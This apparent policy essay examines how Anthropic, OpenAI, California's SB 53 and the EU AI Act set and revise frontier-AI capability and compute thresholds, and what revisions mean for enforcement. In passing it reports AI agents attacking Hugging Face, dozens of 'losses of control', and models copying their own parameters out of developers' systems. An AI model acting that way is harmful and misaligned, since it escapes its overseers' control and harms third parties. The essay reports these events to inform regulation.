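| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, explicitly in AI capabilities and not in researchers' productivity |
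| July 2026 | Progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and twice as fast as it ever was without that help; AI is plausibly a main cause, and further acceleration is likely |

The current version can also be met by models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic (2026) called the April change a clarification prompted by readers. The change still mattered, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. Anyone who took the February threshold to be about productivity would have expected Anthropic to cross it sooner.

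The July change dealt with a harder case. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year. Progress from other sources then slows, so the figure would be 5 without AI, but AI research tools bring it back to 10. AI has doubled the pace, yet the threshold is not met under the July wording because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not a sign of that. The argument is sound, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross.

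Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures imply that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

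The policy illustrates "twice as fast" with an example. If more compute and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, they bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a double-speed year. At 1.97 times the normal pace, the gain would be 9^1.97, or about 76-fold. No available measure of AI progress can reliably distinguish a 76-fold gain from an 81-fold one, so the verdict for July depended on wording and judgment.

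In November, METR published a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. (She works at METR but did not take part in the study.) On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" the doubling. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

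That filing is evidence that the company did not move the threshold in July only to avoid crossing it, since the company declared the threshold crossed four months later.

Once the threshold is crossed, the policy requires outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, comprehensive logging of its AI development and ambitious security research. It requires a pause only if one of the two situations involving competitors applies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on 30 November the company adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company also put off its next large training run by at least six weeks. These voluntary steps slow Anthropic down more directly than anything the policy required at the threshold.

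### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI pointed out this August that this was well before models had today's level of dangerous abilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), the company originally promised not to release any model above "medium risk".

The April 2025 revision dropped the Low and Medium levels, kept High and Critical, and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Outside experts disagreed about whether it was an improvement. The Decoder reported that a new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk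 did not rise.

A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks in either of two ways, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026):

- With suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

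OpenAI's rules call for halting further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out those safeguards. OpenAI therefore had to write them while a model was approaching the threshold.

That model was GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. On 18 August, soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, whose Critical thresholds mostly date from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September,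 named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level.

OpenAI did not change its threshold to keep Astra below it. It was still applying the April 2025 definition on 27 October, eight weeks after Astra's designation, when it released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. OpenAI says Terra has the protections it built for Astra, and those may well be good enough. But OpenAI set the threshold, specified the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient. It has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new requirements such as safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use).

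### When outsiders can tell why a threshold moved

Competitive pressure is the easiest motive to identify because both companies have put it in writing. Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping its pledge, and OpenAI wrote it into a clause about rivals.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one set was not designed to establish the safety margin its policy required. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. A company's claims about measurement are more convincing when they embarrass it, so these admissions suggest that the problems were real, though each change also made the policy easier to follow.

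It is much harder to show that a company moved a threshold because a model was approaching it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to stop, and it put that standard into effect the same month. The company argued that the danger in biology came mostly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, rather than from an employee stealing the model. That may be right. The dates show that Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before having to meet it, but they don't show why.

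Outsiders can settle such cases only with the company's internal data. METR had that data for its studies of Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair concern, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR.

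Whenever companies reword a threshold, they could, without giving away any secrets, state whether their current models cross it under the old wording and under the new one. With that comparison, readers in July 2026 would have known whether any Anthropic model crossed the threshold under one wording but not the other.

### Guesses and moving lines

The companies' main defence is that the early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic has said that it chose its first threshold for autonomous AI partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that models that reached this threshold didn't need the stronger safeguards. Keeping a threshold that a company thinks is wrong would divert its staff from more serious dangers.

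Critics answer that a threshold constrains no one if it moves when a model gets close to it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic no longer has unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had hurt the company in some way, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model.

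If the early thresholds were honest guesses, some should have turned out too lax and others too strict, so corrections should go in both directions. Anthropic's did to some extent. It added the AI research threshold in 2024 and another in 2025 for models that could help state weapons programmes, but both concerned abilities that its models did not yet have. In May 2025 and February 2026, it relaxed requirements that it had to meet immediately or might soon face. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold. The critics' suspicion is therefore reasonable, though a company learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it.

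### What SB 53 requires

California's law requires a large frontier developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could raise a threshold on 1 March 2027, release a model on 5 March that the old threshold would have covered, and publish its justification on 31 March.

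Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its thresholds policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The Trust cannot veto a change. Anthropic's own rules require it to publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

The law may not apply to the best-known frameworks. Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin considers that document weaker and says it has no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own update procedure. If the law applies to these documents instead, a company could change the thresholds in its best-known framework without having to explain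 the change to California.

The legislature could close both gaps with a short amendment. It could require each company to treat all its published capability thresholds as part of its legal framework, and to publish its justification for changing one at least 30 days before the change takes effect. A company could still correct a poorly chosen threshold, but the old one would apply to any model already in training, so the change could not exempt the model that prompted it.

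## What does a change of definition do to compliance and enforcement?

An AI company that rewrites its own threshold knows which of its models the change affects, but a government that changes a legal threshold often doesn't, because developers rarely disclose their training compute. The government has to prove that a model was above the threshold before it can penalise the developer. It also has to decide how the change applies to models already on sale, training runs under way and breaches of the old rule.

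### Has any model passed 10^26?

Analysts disagree about whether any existing model meets California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, published after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, says none does and the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The Center for Data Innovation relies on Epoch AI's estimates, which put Grok 3 above the threshold.

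Brookings is almost certainly wrong that the gap is three orders of magnitude. That would mean 10^23, roughly the compute of GPT-3 in 2020, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are 200 times higher. Brookings also says that the law covers five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. That could be true only if each of them had at least started a training run meant to exceed 10^26. CSIS counted only two companies. But the figures for Grok 3 are also outside estimates, and a court would want the developer's own records.

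Anthropic has written a compliance framework for laws such as SB 53, although CSIS did not think the law covered the company. Anthropic may have trained a model above the law's compute threshold without saying so, or it may just be cautious. California's release reports would not show which explanation is right, because Brookings' list of their contents does not include training compute.

### Records that would settle it

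An auditor can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time and the useful operations each chip performed per second. Suppose a cloud provider's invoices show that a developer used 75 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that maximum, the run used 1.08 × 10^26 operations and the model is covered, but if they averaged 30%, it used 8.1 × 10^25 and the model is not covered.

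So an auditor can't decide a case near the threshold from invoices alone. The auditor also needs either the measured speed of the chips or the number of active parameters and training tokens, which can be used with the rule of thumb to get a second estimate. If the two estimates differ widely, the developer may have left out a stage of training, or some of the chips may have been running failed experiments.

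The records should also show when the developer's forecast changed, because the EU's two-week notification period starts then. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decides on 3 March to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Its notification is due by 17 March, and without a dated record nobody could show that a later notification missed the deadline.

The European Commission's guidelines tell developers whose estimates are below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. Developers above it must explain how they calculated the figure, including any approximations. But a developer that mistakenly estimates its compute to be below the threshold sends nothing, so the Commission sees calculations only from developers that report being covered.

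Requiring developers to file a confidential compute statement for every model above, say, a third of the threshold would close most of this gap. The statement could give the total compute for each stage of training, the method used to calculate it, the margin of error and the dates. These statements would also make later revisions easier, because the regulator could count how many models each proposed threshold would add or remove.

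An independent auditor has to check the statements. The experts who advised Newsom in November recommended that California license AI auditors and consider having the state assign them to companies, according to CalMatters. A METR staff member had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them. An auditor whose client is just below a threshold would feel the same pressure.

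### Models released before the rules began

The EU has already had to introduce new duties for existing models once, when the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models started to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers of later models had to comply at once, and anyone then training or planning a model above 10^25 FLOP had to notify the Commission by 16 August 2025. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026.

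A model's compliance deadline depends on its release date. xAI released Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, in July 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply if the model was available in the EU by the cut-off of 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off and got no grace period.

The Commission also does not require developers of the older models to retrain them or make them unlearn data when they cannot redo past work, but these developers must disclose and justify the gap. Developers with training runs under way could tell the AI Office how and when they would comply, and the Commission promised particular consideration to those releasing their first model with systemic risk.

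The guidelines apply the 2027 deadline to older models throughout their lifecycle, which includes later training by the same developer. So a developer could apparently give a model from July 2025 much more training in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

The guidelines are also lenient about the first year. The duties already applied that year, but the Commission says it will use fines against developers that were not fully compliant *on* 2 August 2026. A developer that notified the Commission ten months late, in June 2026, therefore seems unlikely to be fined for the delay.

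### A higher threshold during an investigation

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it without properly assessing the risk of cyberattacks. While the AI Office is investigating, the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 by delegated act.

| Date | Event | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Must notify the Commission by 15 June, and does |
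| 1 October 2026 | Releases the model | Has the full duties for models with systemic risk |
| 10 January 2027 | AI Office starts investigating | Must answer requests for information |
| 1 February 2027 | Commission adopts the higher threshold | No change yet |
| 1 May 2027 | Higher threshold enters into force | The presumption no longer applies |
| 1 September 2027 | Commission is ready to decide on a fine | Disputed |

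Some of this is settled. The full duties applied until at least 1 May, because a pending change doesn't suspend the law in force. The lighter duties of the tier that begins at 10^23 FLOP still apply. The investigation doesn't have to end in May, because the Commission could still try to prove that the model matches the most advanced ones.

If it couldn't, it's unclear whether the Commission may still fine the developer for the seven months from October to May. The guidelines' sections on classification and enforcement explain how the heavier duties end when the Commission accepts a developer's arguments, but not what happens when the threshold changes.

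Authorities normally judge conduct by the law in force when it occurred, which would allow the fine. The developer would probably cite Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which a lighter penalty applies if the law later provides one for a criminal offence. EU courts have extended this rule to some punitive administrative fines, and the developer would argue that having no duty is the lightest possible penalty.

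The Commission's reason for raising the threshold should matter. If it raised it because the frontier had moved, the old threshold may still have been right in 2026, and the fine should stand. The developer has a much stronger case if the Commission admitted that 10^25 had always covered too many models.

Large fines can depend on the definition. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million up to €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover. The Commission can also demand safeguards or a recall, but those powers would be of little use against a model that no longer met the definition.

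### Designation after release

Now suppose the threshold has already risen to 10^26 FLOP when a different developer starts a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Better algorithms make the model as capable as the best on the market.

| Date | Event | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | Starts training | No duty to notify |
| 1 October 2027 | Releases the model | Has only the lighter duties, as far as it knows |
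| 10 January 2028 | Scientific panel alerts the Commission | No change |
| 1 March 2028 | Commission informs it of the designation | The heavier duties begin |
| 1 September 2028 | Six months have passed | May ask for a reassessment |

The law settles that this designation creates no liability for the five months after release, because the heavier duties begin only on 1 March.

The guidelines give no grace period after that date, however. On 1 March the developer needs evaluations, risk assessments and stronger security, which would take weeks or months to prepare. The Commission would presumably consider this before fining anyone, as it promised to do for runs under way in 2025, but the developer has no right to extra time.

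The case is harder if the Commission doesn't rely on designation. It could argue that the model had matched the most advanced ones since October or earlier, and under the guidelines the duties apply as soon as a model meets that condition. The developer would then have been subject to those duties for months without any duty to notify. The developer would object that EU law requires people to be able to know their obligations in advance, and that it couldn't have known how its model ranked against rivals' unpublished results. That objection seems strong, at least against a fine.

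A developer can protect itself against both problems by signing up to the code of practice's commitments for models with systemic risk, which the Act allows even if its own models don't have that risk. A company with a surprisingly good small model could do the evaluations before release and be largely ready if the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk. The Commission may also reduce a fine if a developer has carried out the code's commitments.

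### If California moved its threshold

Lowering California's threshold would affect training runs in progress as well as finished models. If the Legislature lowered it to 10^25 operations on 1 January 2028, a developer halfway through a run of 3 × 10^25 would become a frontier developer that day. If the developer had earned more than $500 million in 2027, it would also need a safety framework immediately.

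American courts generally presume that a new law does not penalise past conduct unless the legislature clearly says so. The state therefore couldn't normally penalise the developer for releasing an earlier model in 2027 without a report. It could still require the developer to report incidents that happen in 2028, even if they involve the older model, because that duty concerns future events. As Brookings describes the law, developers must also publish a report before modifying a frontier model, so the older model would need one before its next substantial update.

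Raising the threshold could cause more trouble for the state. California courts have long held that when a penalty exists only by statute, repealing the statute can end even pending cases, unless the legislature includes a clause to save them. A developer accused of failing to publish a framework could argue that raising the threshold to 10^27 had repealed the law for its model. Whether a court would treat a change of definition as a repeal is uncertain.

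One sentence in the amending bill would avoid the argument over earlier conduct, and the Legislature has little reason to leave it out. The sentence would read, *This change does not affect duties, investigations or penalties for conduct before its effective date.*

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the same two claims. Neither that article nor NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) mentions SB 53.

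The suit therefore doesn't appear to rely on SB 53, the frontier AI law, though it might still draw on it. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and breaching another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. However, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the claim as one about "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, which the state can prove without SB 53.

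By avoiding SB 53, the state does not have to prove that OpenAI trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. That could be difficult, since published estimates for GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of the threshold. Getting the records might be difficult too, since the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its security incidents with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

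The penalties also differ. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

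Four nonprofit organisations filed a broader suit that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and describes frontier systems as those at "the leading edge of AI capability" without setting a compute threshold. It therefore targets companies that CSIS thought the state frontier laws did not cover.

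General laws of this kind protect the public when a definition is out of date, because they apply to a company's conduct whatever the size of its models. But they mostly work after something has gone wrong. They don't give the state a yearly framework or regular risk summaries, or specify in advance exactly which tests a developer has to run.

### Sizing and timing training runs

Brookings reports that some observers expect developers to keep training runs just below 10^26 operations or to arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. Nvidia did something similar with its chips, but no published evidence shows an AI developer doing it.

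The incentive to stay under the threshold is probably weak except very close to it. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could get the same performance with 10^26 after about two months. One planning 3 × 10^26 would have to wait a year, and no leading company could accept that delay just to avoid writing reports. A company that has already trained one model above 10^26 also remains a frontier developer under California law, so making its next model smaller would not exempt it.

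Compute statements would let a regulator check whether developers are limiting their training runs to stay below the 10^26 threshold. If twelve developers reported runs between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 and only one reported a run between 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26, they would almost certainly be doing so.

Expecting a threshold to change may affect developers' behaviour more than the threshold itself. Developers of older models above 10^25 FLOP must meet the EU's heavier duties by 2 August 2027. If the Commission sent Parliament and the Council a higher threshold by the end of April 2027, and neither objected or asked for more time, it could take effect just before that deadline. A developer whose 2024 model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a reason to put off expensive evaluations until that spring, because the new threshold might exempt the model. If it did, a competitor that had already evaluated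 a similar model would have paid for work the law no longer required.

Developers are less likely to delay releasing a model. Suppose compliance costs €2 million and a new model earns €1 million a week in Europe. Waiting three months for a higher threshold would save the €2 million but lose about €13 million in sales. Delay might make sense for a free research model, or for a company that can release its product elsewhere first.

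The Commission has not said whether it will change the threshold before August 2027, which makes waiting more attractive. It could reduce this incentive by announcing its decision well in advance.

### Incident reports from exempted models

When a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP leaves the EU's systemic-risk category, its developer no longer has to report serious incidents involving it. The AI Office interprets that duty to include reporting cyberattacks related to the model and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems. The exemption would therefore remove the kind of report that matters most after the events of 2026.

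The AI Act exempts many developers of open-source models from documenting their models for regulators and other companies, unless the model has systemic risk. Raising the threshold could therefore end these developers' documentation duties along with their duty to report incidents.

Outside research is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. NPR notes that the 80 losses of control exceed both the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly and the number independent researchers had found. California learned the number by investigating the company. SB 53's incident categories are so narrow that the law would not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents, but the gap between 80 and the public count suggests how much a regulator misses without a broad reporting duty.

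Some companies might keep reporting voluntarily. Brookings expects transparency reports and risk assessments to become normal requirements when companies seek customers or investors, and thinks companies are unlikely to use different safety practices in different states. That is plausible for documents that customers ask to see, but less so for reports about a company's own failures.

Losing the reports also makes the next revision harder, because a lack of reports about the exempted models would not show that those models were safe.

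### Rules for the transition

A lower threshold should normally come with notice. Six months would let a developer finish evaluations or change a planned training run, and if efficiency triples every year, the threshold would be only about 1.7 times too high by the time it took effect. Notice is a bad idea when testers have confirmed that a particular model is dangerous, because its developer could keep selling it for six months without safeguards. The regulator should deal with that model separately and at once.

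Models already on sale need an exemption, known as grandfathering, with a fixed end date. A permanent exemption would give developers a reason to rush out models before a lower threshold took effect and then keep improving them. The EU's two-year period seems long for this purpose, since a model can gain a lot of ability in that time. A better rule might end the exemption after one year, or sooner if the developer gave the model substantial further training.

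When a threshold rises, duties on models that now fall below it should lapse in stages, because some duties cost far less than others and remain useful for longer. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a legislature might choose a schedule like this one.

| Duty | When it would end |
|---|---|
| New risk assessments and evaluations | When the higher threshold takes effect |
| Reporting serious incidents | Two years later, or on withdrawal of the model if that is sooner |
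| Protecting the parameters against theft | Once equally capable models are freely available |
| Keeping compute records and test results | Five years after the change |

Evaluations are the most expensive requirement, so ending them first gives the developer most of the savings. Incident reporting costs almost nothing unless there is an incident. Security requirements should last until a thief would gain nothing by stealing the model, which depends little on how far the frontier has moved.

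Notice periods and grandfathering delay the protection a lower threshold is meant to provide, while staged duties delay the savings from a higher threshold. If missing a dangerous model is worse than burdening a harmless one, notice periods should be short and staged duties should last for a fairly long time.

California's Legislature could write all of these rules into one bill, but the European Commission has less freedom. It can move the threshold in Article 51 by delegated act, and could probably delay the date on which a new one applies, but it cannot amend the duties in Article 55 that way. Parliament and the Council would therefore probably have to change the Act to keep requiring incident reports for models that leave the category.
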